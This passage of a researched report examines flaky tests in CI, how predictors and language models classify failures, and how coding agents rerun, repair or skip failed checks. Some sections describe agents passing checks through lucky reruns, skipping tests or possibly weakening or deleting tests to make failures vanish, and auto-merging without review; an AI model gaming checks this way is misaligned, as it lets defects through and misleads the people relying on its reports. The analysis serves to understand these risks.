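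Other tests on the same list probably fail for different reasons. One, which performs encryption in several threads, accounted for about 28 of the 103 failed runs because it was too slow on emulated processors. On one such processor it took about 180 seconds, close to the 200-second limit. Another test crashed once in a sample of 20 runs. In a separate report, andrewleech thought the emulator might be causing the timeouts but took the crash as a sign of a real defect, since slowness alone shouldn't make a program crash.

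### Why the share differs between kinds of software

The evidence is consistent with anywhere from about 6% to about a third of repaired flaky tests involving a real defect in the product. The range is wider for the share of intermittent failures, because a single bug can cause most of the failures in a project's CI, as the one in MicroPython may have done.

Software that runs many threads has more places where a race condition can occur. A database or language interpreter coordinates threads in its own code, so a timing failure in its tests is fairly likely to be a product defect. User interface tests have more causes of failure outside the product. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* cites a study by Romano and colleagues of 235 flaky user interface tests, in which the most common cause was asynchronous waiting, followed by the environment and the program that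 runs the tests. Waiting problems can also affect users, for example if a button responds before the page has loaded its data, but many occur only because the test clicks sooner than a person would.

The share of intermittent failures that are real defects also depends on how a team sets up its tests. Until early 2024, SAP's developers gave each system test its own time limit, often close to the time it normally took. Reports of timeouts fell sharply once the company introduced a global limit. Removing false alarms raises the share of real defects among the remaining failures, even if the product hasn't changed. For example, if a team has 90 false alarms and 10 failures from real bugs each month, 10% of its failures are real. If it cuts the false alarms to 10, half of its failures are real. Rerunning every failure is then much riskier than the team's past experience suggests.

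## Can a tool or a model tell a false alarm from a real failure?

Some tools recognise most false alarms without a rerun, but they also mistake some real failures for flaky ones. The accuracy figures researchers usually report don't show how many. The clearest example comes from Chromium, where a predictor was correct for 99% of the failures it called flaky but missed three-quarters of the failures that most deserved attention.

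### Flaky and consistent failures in Chromium

Chromium's CI service has about 200,000 tests and uses rerun-until-pass. It reruns a failed test up to five times and marks it as flaky if a rerun passes. A build fails only if some test fails all six attempts.

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) collected the results of 10,000 consecutive Linux builds over nine months of 2022. They found 1,833,831 flaky failures, where the test passed on a rerun of the same build, and 17,171 consistent failures, where the test never passed. They treated the consistent failures as regressions, where new code had broken something that used to work. Every build had at least one flaky test (178 on average), but only 2,415 had a consistent failure.

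The researchers then tried a popular kind of predictor, which counts the words in a test's source code and learns which ones are typical of flaky tests. Words about waiting, for example, might suggest that a test is flaky. The researchers trained the predictor on the first 8,000 builds and applied it to the failures in the last 2,000.

| | Predictor's verdict: flaky | Predictor's verdict: not flaky | Total |
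|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky failures | 215,068 | 2,435 | 217,503 |
| Consistent failures | 1,768 | 552 | 2,320 |

The predictor called 216,836 failures flaky and was right about 215,068 of them, a precision of 99.2%. It recognised 98.9% of the flaky failures, which is its recall. But it wrongly called 1,768 of the 2,320 consistent failures (76.2%) flaky.

Both results are possible because there were 94 flaky failures for every consistent one. The 1,768 mistakes make up most of the consistent failures but less than 1% of the "flaky" verdicts. A program that labelled every failure flaky would have had a precision of 98.9% without recognising any regressions.

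The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is harder to inflate in this way. If a and b are the numbers in the first row of the table and c and d those in the second, then

MCC = (a × d - b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. This one scored 0.20.

The predictor misses real failures partly because it classifies tests, while a developer needs to know whether a particular failure is real. If it reads only the test's code, it gives the same result whether the test failed because of a slow machine or because someone broke the product. Of the 1,768 missed failures, 463 came from tests that had flaked during the training period, so it was fair to call those tests flaky even though these failures were real. The other 1,305 came from tests with no such history.

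### Training on failures instead of tests

Haben and colleagues next trained the predictor on individual failures, then added data about each run, such as how long it took and how often the test had flaked in the previous 35 builds.

| Predictor | Consistent failures called flaky, of 2,320 | Flaky failures called real, per build | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests | 1,768 (76.2%) | 1.2 | 0.20 |
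| Trained on failures | about 470 (20.3%) | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained on failures, with run data | about 980 (42.3%) | 1.4 | 0.42 |

The predictor with the best correlation score missed twice as many regressions as the one trained on failures alone. Its score was higher because it raised far fewer false alerts. A team that considers a missed regression much worse than a wasted investigation might prefer the second predictor, but would have to investigate about ten false alarms for each regression caught. Haben and colleagues considered neither predictor good enough for Chromium.

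*Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2021) reported a much higher MCC, up to 0.95, for an earlier Chromium predictor. That predictor could also use error output and stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error), which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers also split the failures at random between training and evaluation, whereas a team using a predictor in daily work can train it only on past failures. If one bug makes a test fail in ten builds, a random split will probably put some of those failures in each group, so the predictor is evaluated on a bug that was in its training data. In the 2023 study, the researchers found that shuffling the data this way greatly overstated performance.

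### Flaky tests that catch regressions

Of the 2,343 Chromium tests that failed consistently in some build, 897 (38%) were flaky in another. Haben and colleagues attribute about a third of the consistent failures to tests that had flaked at other times. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, every test that failed consistently had also flaked at other times, so if Chromium had ignored all tests known to be flaky, it would have seen no consistent failures in those builds.

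This is evidence against ignoring flaky tests, for example by quarantining them. It isn't direct evidence against rerunning them, because the CI service reran these tests and the builds still failed. Later papers have sometimes blurred the difference. The Chromium study's 76% figure is the error rate of the first predictor, most of whose mistakes involved tests with no record of flakiness in the training data. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) instead cites it as the share of regressions that would be missed by ignoring all failures of flaky tests.

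One regression can make several builds fail before someone fixes it, so the 1,766 builds don't represent 1,766 separate bugs. Some of the failures may also be false alarms that the reruns failed to clear. A flaky test that fails half the time will fail six times in a row in 1.6% of builds, and if a build contains ten such tests, there is a 15% chance that at least one will fail all six times. Very flaky tests exist in Chromium, where 9.5% of the flaky tests had flaked in each of the previous 35 builds.

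The study's main limit is that it can't show how many intermittent bugs the rerun rule let through. Suppose a new race condition makes a test fail half the time. The test has a 98% chance of passing at least once in six attempts, and the CI service then labels it flaky. Haben and colleagues take their labels from that service, so they would count this regression among the 1.83 million flaky failures, and a predictor trained on the labels would learn to classify similar failures as flaky. The study's miss rates therefore apply only to regressions that made a test fail every time.

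### Did the failing test run the changed code?

DeFlaker, a tool for Java projects, looks for flaky failures without rerunning tests. It records which lines of code have changed since the previous version and which lines each test executes. If a test passed on the previous version and now fails without executing any changed line, DeFlaker reports the failure as flaky.

For new intermittent bugs, checking whether the failed test ran changed code can be more useful than rerunning it. If a change adds a race condition to the payment code and a payment test that runs the new lines fails, DeFlaker doesn't label the failure flaky. A team that reran the test up to five times would probably get a pass and dismiss the failure. DeFlaker's advantage disappears if the team then reruns every failure it didn't label flaky and accepts the first pass.

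Bell, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) report in *DeFlaker* that their tool found 95.5% of confirmed flaky failures, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. A false alarm here is a failure that DeFlaker flagged as flaky but that never passed on a rerun. The detailed results, reproduced in Yoo's course slides, *Test Flakiness*, cover 5,328 new failures from the histories of 26 projects. The researchers reran each failure up to five times in the same process, then up to five times in a new process, and finally up to five times after deleting the compiled files and rebooting the machine. Of these failures, 5,075 passed on a rerun, and DeFlaker had flagged 4,846 of those.

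DeFlaker also flagged as flaky 80 (32%) of the 253 failures that never passed when rerun. The 1.5% error rate comes from dividing 80 by all 5,328 failures. As in Chromium, the large number of flaky failures makes the error rate look small. The true rate may be lower than 32%, since some of the 80 could still have been flaky.

DeFlaker can mislabel a real failure as flaky because a change can break a test that never executes the changed code. Suppose a change to the shop's checkout code leaves a discount switched on in shared memory, and a later test of delivery prices fails because of the discount. DeFlaker would label the failure flaky because the test runs none of the checkout code. It would also label a failure flaky if the cause was an old race condition in unchanged code.

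The tool also makes tests run up to 12% slower and requires special software to record the executed lines, according to Alshammari and colleagues. Haben and colleagues ruled out such tools for Chromium because its code is in several languages and recording the executed lines would add a lot of overhead.

In the DeFlaker experiment, reruns in the same process cleared only 1,162 failures, or 23% of the flaky ones. Reruns in a new process cleared another 3,024, and reruns after a reboot cleared the remaining 889. About 94% of the flaky failures passed on the first rerun of the kind that cleared them. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend switching to a different kind of rerun rather than repeating the same one. This saves time on false alarms, but a new process also removes the leftover state that revealed bugs such as the shop's outdated prices.

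### Has the same failure happened before?

Developers often recognise a flaky failure from its error message. An, Yoon and colleagues (2023) automated this for SAP HANA in *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*. In their data, 87% of the failed test suites were flaky. In one test case, 52 of 54 failures over six months came from the same refused database connection, and the error messages for those 52 differed only in the network addresses.

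The method works in these steps:

1. After a failure, the system collects the error message and the stack trace.
2. It removes details that vary between runs. In the message, it replaces every number with a placeholder. In the trace, it keeps only the names of files and functions, and drops the calls that merely started the test.
3. It looks up the result in a memory of earlier flaky failures. If everything that failed has a match, the system calls the failure flaky and skips the reruns.
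4. Otherwise it reruns the suite three times. If any rerun passes, it adds the new symptoms to the memory.

The memory contains only flaky failures, because no number of reruns can prove that a failure isn't flaky.

An and colleagues simulated this on SAP's records from January to June 2022. Precision was about 96% or higher for every setting they tried, while recall ranged from 42% to 76%. The setting that recognised the most flaky failures saved 62% of the machine time spent on reruns. When they left the variable details in, recall at that setting fell from 76% to 50%.

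These figures cover only the 13,168 failures with usable messages, or 22% of the total. Flaky failures outnumbered consistent ones in this group by only three to one, so precision is more informative here than it was for Chromium. The reported precision and recall imply that the method wrongly dismissed about 310 of the 3,311 consistent failures, or 9%, as flaky.

Some of those dismissals were probably correct. The researchers examined 82 apparent mistakes that occurred at every setting. In 39 cases, developers had reviewed the results and merged the change anyway. The researchers could rerun 24 of those failures, and all 24 proved flaky, although each had already failed four times in a row. The other 43 cases, where the change had not been merged, mostly had vague messages, such as a notice that a test had failed with no further detail.

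Matching failure messages can hide a real failure that plain reruns would catch. Suppose a race condition in the database occasionally makes a test fail with a distinctive message. The test passes on a rerun, so the system stores the message as a sign of flakiness. If a later change makes the race happen every time, reruns would block the change, but the system would match the message and skip them. At the most lenient setting, one earlier flaky failure is enough for a match. SAP has a safeguard because it tests the code again after merging, without matching.

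Other projects may not get results as good as SAP's. Alshammari and colleagues tried matching on 498 flaky tests from 22 open-source Java projects. To get real failures of the same tests for comparison, they inserted small faults into the product code and kept the failures that recurred in all 20 reruns. The 80,530 flaky failures in their data were very repetitive, with only 763 distinct combinations of error type and stack trace.

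Those combinations differed from the ones for real failures in some projects but not in others. In Ambari, matching identified 98% of the flaky failures and mislabelled fewer than 0.1% of the real ones as flaky. In HttpCore, a library for web connections, it identified none of the flaky failures and mislabelled 26% of the real ones. Across all 22 projects, it identified 46% of the flaky failures and mislabelled 6% of the real ones.

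Errors that name a specific problem were the easiest to match. One such error, which means a program can't find another computer's network address, was almost always flaky in some projects. In three others it occurred only in real failures, so a team can't adopt another project's list of harmless errors. Failed assertions were the hardest to match, because a message that two values differ looks the same whether the cause is a slow machine or a wrong calculation.

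A method that gives more weight to unusual words in the failure log did much better. It correctly identified 99% of the flaky failures and mislabelled 1% of the real ones as flaky. But it also used line numbers, and all the failures in a project came from a single version of its code. In daily work, line numbers shift as people edit the code, so the method would probably lose some of this advantage. The inserted faults also had to cause a failure every time, which leaves out intermittent bugs, as in the Chromium study.

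### Language models that see only the test

A language model can read a test it has never encountered and needs no record of past failures. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b the code of individual tests and asked whether each test was flaky. They tried a plain question, a question with instructions to reason about possible problems, and a version that added six worked examples.

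| Collection of Java tests | Tests | Share flaky | Best MCC | How GPT-OSS-120b reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of IDoFT | 3,813 | 85% | 0.27 | With worked examples |
| FlakeBench | 8,574 | 3% | 0.17 | With the plain question |

On IDoFT, no model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the rule of calling every test flaky. On FlakeBench, about nine in ten of the tests that the best model called flaky were labeled "not flaky". Some of those labels may be wrong because they are based on only 100 runs, which can easily miss a test that rarely fails.

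GPT-4o also changed its verdict on up to 25% of the FlakeBench tests when the researchers asked again, even though they had chosen the setting that should make its output as repeatable as possible.

To find out whether the task was possible, two reviewers read 50 flaky tests from IDoFT and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to recognise each as flaky. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, but most ratings were clearly above or below the middle. One test compared two pieces of JSON text, a data format that doesn't guarantee the order of its entries, so the problem was visible in the test. Another checked a counter that had to be reset after each run, but the code that increased it was elsewhere, and nothing in the test suggested that the counter needed resetting.

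Stronger models have appeared since these three, but they still can't use information they aren't given. Berndt and colleagues report that in a few informal trials, the models improved when they also received the relevant surrounding code.

Some earlier studies reported much higher scores for models trained specifically on flaky tests. When Berndt and colleagues re-examined one of these studies, they found that the model scored an F1 of 91.5% on one project by calling every test flaky. In another project, most of the repaired tests contained the same added line, and checking for that line alone gave an F1 of 96%.

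*NeuroFlake*, by Hoque and Ahmed (2026), describes a similar weakness. When they altered the tests, the scores of existing models fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, which suggests that those models relied on superficial features such as variable names. Their own system lost only 4 to 7 points and reached an F1 of 69% on FlakeBench, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. But even a perfect score would only identify flaky tests, and the Chromium results show that flaky tests also catch regressions.

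### When an agent calls a failure unrelated

A coding agent that dismisses a failed check as unrelated to its change makes the same kind of judgement as these predictors. It has some advantages over a model that sees only the test, since it can usually read the change, the failure log and the surrounding code, and run the test again. None of these studies measured how often such an agent is right.

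The agent's claim may mean either that its change didn't cause the failure or that nothing is wrong with the product. Evidence that the test ran none of the changed code supports only the first. For example, the failure in MicroPython's garbage collector was unrelated to nearly every pull request it held up, but it may still have come from a real race condition.

The reliability of a "flaky" verdict also depends on what share of the failures are real. In the Chromium data, where about 1% of failures were consistent, only 0.8% of the first predictor's "flaky" verdicts were wrong. Real failures are probably much more common with an agent's unfinished code. If half of the failures were real and error rates stayed the same, 44% of the predictor's "flaky" verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 11% for SAP's message matching. An agent that dismisses a failure only because the test has been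 flaky before uses even less information than SAP's method, which also compares the failure message.

A failure with the same specific message on the version without the agent's change would be more convincing evidence that the change didn't cause the failure. A single pass on that version shows little. If the test fails one time in ten regardless of the change, the agent would have to run it 29 times on the old version to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

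## What changes when AI agents write the code and the tests?

The rerun formulas are the same whoever writes the code, but agents can change their inputs, such as how many attempts a change gets and how often the tests fail on correct code. No published study has counted the intermittent bugs that agents merged after a lucky pass, so nobody knows how large the problem is. Four differences between agents and human developers could make it larger.

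| Difference | Measured or argued |
|---|---|
| More candidate changes reach the check | Argued. Researchers have counted agents' pull requests and CI runs, but not the extra defects that pass |
| An agent can rerun a check at little cost to itself | Argued. Some published instructions allow reruns, but no study shows how often agents use them |
| One agent may write both the code and its test | Partly measured. Researchers know how often agents change both, but not how often the test repeats the code's mistake |
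| A failed run prompts an edit, which a lucky pass then seems to confirm | Argued. Several products work this way, but no study shows how often the edit was useless |

### More changes and cheaper reruns

If agents send a team three times as many changes with the same mix of defects, the team will accept three times as many defective changes, although the defective share of accepted changes stays the same. In the earlier example with false alarms, a team that allowed six attempts accepted about 98 defective changes out of 1,000 submitted, and it would accept about 294 out of 3,000. Allowing only one attempt would block 90 correct changes instead of 30, and a team with no extra people to investigate them has more reason to rerun the tests until they pass.

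Agents already generate a lot of CI activity. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers 61,837 workflow runs from 3,067 agent pull requests, about 20 per pull request. A project may start several workflows for each version of the code, so these aren't 20 attempts at the same check. The study measures reliability as the share of runs that succeed, which doesn't show whether a success came from better code or from luck.

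Reruns also need less human attention when an agent handles them, though the machine time still costs money. A person facing a long wait has some reason to read the logs before rerunning a test, but an agent can wait while its user does something else. Under OpenAI's *babysit-pr* instructions, Codex checks a pull request once a minute until someone merges or closes it, or until Codex needs help.

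### One author for the code and its test

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that agents changed tests in 2,176 of the 4,387 pull requests (49.6%) in which they changed product code.

If the same agent writes the code and the test, the test may repeat the mistake in the code. For example, an agent that doesn't account for two workers recording an order at the same moment will probably write a test in which one worker records two orders in turn. That test passes every time, so the failure rate q is 0 and every rerun rule accepts the faulty code. Human developers can make the same mistake, and no study shows whether agents make it more often.

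The coverage study measured how much of the new code the tests ran, using merged pull requests from projects that the researchers could build. In Python, the existing tests ran 27.0% of the lines that agents had added or changed, and in 64.8% of the pull requests they ran none of those lines. In Java, the existing tests ran 61.5% of the added or changed lines. Where agents had also changed tests, those changes increased coverage in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests and 35.9% of the Java ones.

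Tests can't catch a defect in a line they don't run, so the defect gets through on the first attempt. For much of the Python code in this sample, missing tests were therefore a more basic problem than reruns. Error handling had especially poor coverage. The tests didn't run 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors. These blocks often handle timeouts and lost connections, which are hard to produce on demand.

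An agent that controls both the code and the test can also make a failure disappear by weakening or deleting the test. The study contains only a hint of this. In the Java pull requests where agents' test changes left coverage incomplete and no better than before, they deleted 82 tests and added 31. There were only about two dozen of these pull requests, and people also delete tests for good reasons, so the numbers don't show that agents were hiding failures.

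### Races and deadlocks in generated code

Models do write race conditions, and *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured how often. The study gave 23 language models 115 problems that each called for a multithreaded Java program. The researchers took 43 problems from a standard textbook, used a Gemini model to write variations, and kept 72 of those after checking them by hand. In one problem, several threads increase a shared counter, much like the shop's order count.

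The researchers compiled each program and ran it through Java Pathfinder, a model checker that works through all possible thread interleavings, whereas an ordinary test run tries only one. The number of interleavings grows very quickly, so the problems specified few threads and repetitions. The checker stopped at a time limit or at ten times the number of steps that the reference solution needed. A program counted as correct only if it compiled and the checker found no error.

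| Model | Correct programs, of 115 | Race conditions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 (77%) | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 (68%) | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 (66%) | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 69 (60%) | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 (50%) | 9 | 0 |

A deadlock occurs when threads wait for one another forever, so the program hangs. The four strongest models produced a race condition or deadlock in about 7% to 10% of their programs. Across all 23 models, there were 71 races (2.7%) and 47 deadlocks (1.8%) in 2,645 programs. Those averages are low mainly because nearly half of the programs didn't compile. Of the programs that compiled, about 5% had a race and 3% had a deadlock.

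These rates are approximate. The paper's printed totals, 77 races and 68 deadlocks, are higher than the sums of its rows, and its error counts don't account for every failed program. The paper doesn't compare the models with human programmers, so it can't show whether models write more races than people do. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

The study doesn't show how often each bug would make an ordinary test fail, because the checker looks for any interleaving that goes wrong, however rare. Some of the races may make a test fail only once in thousands of runs. Other errors would probably appear every time. In one example, two threads in a pool waited for work that never came, apparently because the program never shut the pool down. The checker reached this state after 26 steps, seemingly on the first interleaving it tried. A test that waits for the program to exit would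 catch that bug on the first run and every rerun.

The models also had to write the main method that starts the threads, which is similar to writing a test for their own code. Huang and colleagues inspected 23 programs that never started a second thread and judged that 19 were designed for concurrent use. One defined a vehicle tracker that several threads could safely share, but its main method only created the tracker and ended. A test written like that can't expose any race between threads.

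Passing the model checker didn't prove that a program met the problem's requirements. The researchers read 115 of the 829 programs that passed and found nine with other mistakes, such as passing the wrong variable between threads.

Generating extra programs helped when the check was this strict. With three programs per problem, GPT-5 produced at least one correct program for 91% of the problems, up from 77% with one. If its failures had been independent, the figure would have been 99%, so some problems were hard for it on every try.

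### Generated tests for four database systems

A model can add flaky tests even when the product code is correct. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large to extend more than 5,000 test files from SAP HANA, MySQL, SQLite and DuckDB with tests for extra corner cases, giving them one file per request. They ran the existing and the generated tests 30 times each.

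| Database | Flaky existing tests | Flaky tests from GPT-4o | Flaky tests from Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 | 5 of 1,678 | 6 of 1,773 |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 | 1 of 550 | 4 of 560 |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 | 6 of 52,276 |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 | 47 of 100,794 |

(For the generated tests, the totals include only those that passed. The SQLite and DuckDB figures count a test again for each database configuration it runs on.)

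The two models together produced 115 flaky tests. In SAP HANA, generated tests were flaky about five times as often as existing ones (0.32% against 0.07%), but in MySQL they were flaky slightly less often. With so few flaky tests, both differences are imprecise estimates. The comparison also favors the existing tests, because developers have had years to repair them, while the generated tests came straight from the models.

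Of the 115 flaky tests, 72, all for DuckDB, relied on rows being in a certain order without sorting them. Another 12 left behind state that changed their own result on the next run, and 9 had concurrency problems. One DuckDB test, which both models wrote, filled a table with 10,000 random numbers and checked that a measure of their spread was exactly 250, so a rerun could pass only by chance.

Most of these are faults in the tests, so a rerun that clears the failure doesn't by itself let a product bug through. The harm comes later, when the tests raise the background flake rate f for everyone's changes. At the SAP HANA rate, a team that adds 1,000 generated tests gets about three flaky ones. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, a correct change fails the check 27% of the time, which gives the team a strong incentive to accept any pass.

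When the researchers twice repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on the DuckDB files that had produced its 42 flaky tests, the same flaws came back in 37 cases the first time and 40 the second. An agent that discards a flaky test and writes another may therefore get one with the same flaw.

### Copying a coin flip

Models also copy flakiness from the tests they see. In one SAP HANA file, the existing tests called a function that increased a counter and never reset it. Both models used the function in the same way, which accounts for nine of the 12 generated tests in which one run changed the results of later runs.

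Berndt and colleagues then made every existing C++ test for SAP HANA and MySQL flaky by adding a line that made the test fail on a simulated coin flip. They asked the models to extend the files as before.

| New tests that contained the coin flip | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 1,939 of 2,794 (69%) | 2,012 of 2,591 (78%) |
| MySQL | 331 of 792 (42%) | 507 of 867 (58%) |

The models usually copied the coin-flip line into all the new tests for a file or into none of them. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the supplied file for SAP HANA because its source code is private, while they had probably learned something about MySQL's public code in training. The experiment exaggerates the risk in real projects, where only a few tests in a file are likely to be flaky. Every test in the supplied file contained the line, so a model could easily treat it as a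 project convention.

Both models date from 2024, and neither could run the tests it wrote. A current agent can, but one run isn't enough to rule out flakiness. Engineers at Meta ran each generated test five times before showing it to a developer, according to Berndt and colleagues. A test that fails at random half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five runs, but one that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance.

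The study has the same weakness, because 30 runs are almost certain to expose a test that fails 15% of the time but have only a 26% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time. The researchers also ran the tests in isolated containers, which hides most failures caused by machine load or other tests. The true number of flaky tests is therefore probably higher than the study found, among both generated and existing tests.

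### Warning signs in agents' test files

A larger comparison, *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate of calls that often go with flaky tests in agents' test files than in people's, but it didn't measure flakiness. It covered 179,732 files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's. A program searched each Python test file for calls such as fixed pauses, random numbers, the current time and access to files or the network. The rate was 0.44 for agents and 0.30 for people. A random sample of agent files, equal in number to the human ones, had a rate of 0.41.

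The paper defines this rate in two ways, as the share of tests with a warning sign and as the number of warning signs in a file. Only the second fits its other results. File access appeared in 4.6% of agent files, and adding the other categories brings the total to about 11%, compared with 9% for files written by people. The share of files with any warning sign can't exceed those totals, so 0.44 and 0.30 must be average counts per file.

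A test can also show a warning sign without being flaky. For example, a test that opens a file it has just created may pass every time. The paper's method includes running samples of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but the paper reports no results from those runs, and according to its introduction, the researchers did not execute the tests. The study therefore confirmed no flaky tests in either group.

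The two groups of files may not be comparable either. The program detected an assertion, the statement that checks a result against the expected one, in 16% of the agent files and 7% of the human ones. It counted warning signs only inside test functions, so the human files may have lower counts partly because fewer of them contain tests that the program could detect. Dividing the same warning signs among only the files with a detected assertion reverses the result, giving about 4.3 per file for people and 2.7 for agents. This correction is crude because the program missed some common ways of writing assertions, but it shows that the original gap is weak evidence of a difference between agents and people.

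Reading only the test code has the same limit here as it did for the models that classify tests. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) also argues this.

### Instructions for handling flaky failures

The most detailed public evidence about how agents should handle flaky failures comes from instructions written for them. In its *babysit-pr* instructions, OpenAI tells Codex to read the logs before deciding whether to edit the code or rerun a failed job. Codex should treat timeouts, network outages and machines that fail to start as probably flaky or unrelated to the code. If the cause is unclear, it should investigate once before rerunning the job.

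OpenAI also tells Codex not to change tests, build scripts or CI settings to get rid of an unrelated failure. Codex's final report should include the number of reruns it used for flaky failures, so the user can see that the pass wasn't the first result.

These rules can still misclassify a real bug. A deadlock makes a test hang until its time limit, so the log may show only a timeout. If new code deadlocks on one run in ten, a rerun passes 90% of the time. As with DeFlaker, a real bug can also look unrelated to the change because the test it breaks covers unchanged code.

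Tessl's *baby sit*, a copy of similar instructions for the agent open-swe, allows at most three flaky reruns for each version of the code. On cloud runs, the agent has to record the name of the failed check and its evidence each time. But the count resets when the agent submits a new version. If a defect makes a check fail 90% of the time, the check has a 34% chance of passing at least once in the first run and three reruns. If the agent makes two edits that don't affect the defect and uses every rerun on each version, it gets up to 12 attempts and the chance rises to 72%.

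Other instructions put more emphasis on speed. An agent skill for OpenSearch Dashboards, available through SkillsMP, reruns the failed jobs in each required check and is advertised as turning flaky CI "from a time-sink into an automated background task".

None of these documents shows what agents do in practice, since an agent may ignore an instruction or misread a log. Individual cases provide some evidence that a check can stop an agent. *Why Are AI Agent–Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) describes a pull request that kept failing CI through several automated commits and that a maintainer closed without merging. This kind of case is easy to find because the failure persisted. If the failure had been intermittent and the tests had passed after the second commit, the pull request would have looked like a successful repair.

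### Automatic repair of failed checks

Several companies now sell features that respond to a failed check with an edit. Since May 2026, paying business users of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, have been able to click a button on a failed job to have Copilot investigate, add a fix to the pull request and ask them to review it, according to GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Codegen's *Checks Auto-Fixer* starts automatically and makes up to three repair attempts by default. If a race condition makes the check fail 30% of the time and none of the three edits helps, there is still a 97% chance that at least one of the three following runs passes.

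A useless edit can do more damage than a plain rerun because it changes the code. In the example of 1,000 changes, false alarms block 30 correct ones on the first attempt. A rerun would leave the code in those 30 unchanged, but a repair agent that treats every failure as real would edit all of them and might introduce new defects. VGV warns in *Auto-Fix CI Failures* that its bot doesn't distinguish flaky failures from real ones, tries to fix both, and may add speculative changes. The bot also looks only at the latest run when a workflow is rerun on the same code, so it misses the evidence that the result varies.

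Google avoids many of these spurious fixes by not trying to fix failures in known flaky tests. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, which repairs changes that fail tests at Google. Before FlowAgent starts, a filter removes known flaky tests and tests that were already failing. However, if a new bug makes a known flaky test fail, a developer has to notice the bug without FlowAgent's help.

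Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes a riskier approach. Under the standard prompt in Cursor's *CI autofix*, the agent should open a pull request that fixes the bug if the latest commit caused the failure, or one that skips the test if the test is flaky. If it isn't confident of either, it should do nothing. Skipping a test stops the false alarms but also removes whatever protection the test gave. In MicroPython, people skipped a test that may have been detecting a real race in the garbage collector.

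Agents can also repair flaky tests. Semaphore's *Flaky Test API Now GA, New Auto-Fix Skill, Skill Quality Improvements* gives the company's own figure of about $1 to $1.50 per fix. At that price, a team may find it easier to try another edit than to pay a developer to find the cause.

Repeated runs can show whether such a repair stopped the intermittent failures. *How GitHub Copilot Fixes Flaky Tests in CI*, from the software company Faros AI, describes a test that passed all 100 runs with Copilot's fix and only about 23 of 100 without it. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, although 100 passes would be weak evidence of a repair if the test had failed only 1% of the time before. Repeated passes also can't show whether the agent fixed a faulty test or made the test stop detecting a fault in the product.

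A person can still catch a spurious fix by asking why the edit should have worked. In its guide to automatic CI repair with Codex, OpenAI tells users to review the resulting pull request like any other contribution. Atlassian's *Fix flaky tests with AI within Bitbucket* describes a similar process where the agent opens a draft and a person merges it.

Some products make that step optional. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can respond to CI failures without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* says users of the desktop version can also turn on automatic merging. If a user turns on both and the project doesn't require human review, a useless edit and one lucky pass could be enough to merge an intermittent bug.

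## Which rerun policies keep defective code out?

Rerunning only failed checks can't keep out an intermittent bug if the check passes the first time. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, with a background flake rate of 5%, 47.5 of the 100 intermittent bugs get in this way. To stop those bugs, a team has to rerun checks that have passed, which takes machine time and blocks more correct changes.

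Most policies can be compared by three measures alone, which are how many intermittent bugs they admit, how many correct changes they block and how much machine time they use. Checking each of the 1,000 changes once takes 1,000 runs. Accepting a change that passes in any of up to three attempts takes about 1,710 runs, more than half of them for the 300 changes that fail every time. Requiring ten passes, and stopping at the first failure, takes about 5,300 runs.

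### A separate verdict for "passed on rerun"

A team can keep the reruns but use three verdicts: passed, failed, and passed on rerun. A change that passed on rerun then waits until someone has looked at the failed attempt. With up to three attempts, the 1,000 changes divide like this:

| Verdict | Correct changes | Defective changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 570 | 47.5 |
| Passed on rerun | 29.9 | 38.0 |
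| Failed | 0.1 | 314.5 |

Someone has to examine 68 changes, more than half of which are defective. If that person judges four out of five correctly, the team admits about 55 intermittent bugs, compared with 85.5 under rerun-until-pass, and blocks 6 correct changes, compared with 30 under a single attempt. If the person approves everything, the outcome is the same as under rerun-until-pass.

The reviewer needs a record of every attempt, including the log of any failure and the machine it happened on. *Flake Portal*, a guide to one of Chromium's tools, describes a partial record of this kind. The tool lists a test as a "hidden flake" if its first run and first retry failed and a later retry passed, and it links flaky tests to bug reports. A team that wants to judge individual changes should also record tests that failed and then passed on the first retry, since a bug that makes a test fail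 half the time will often produce this pattern.

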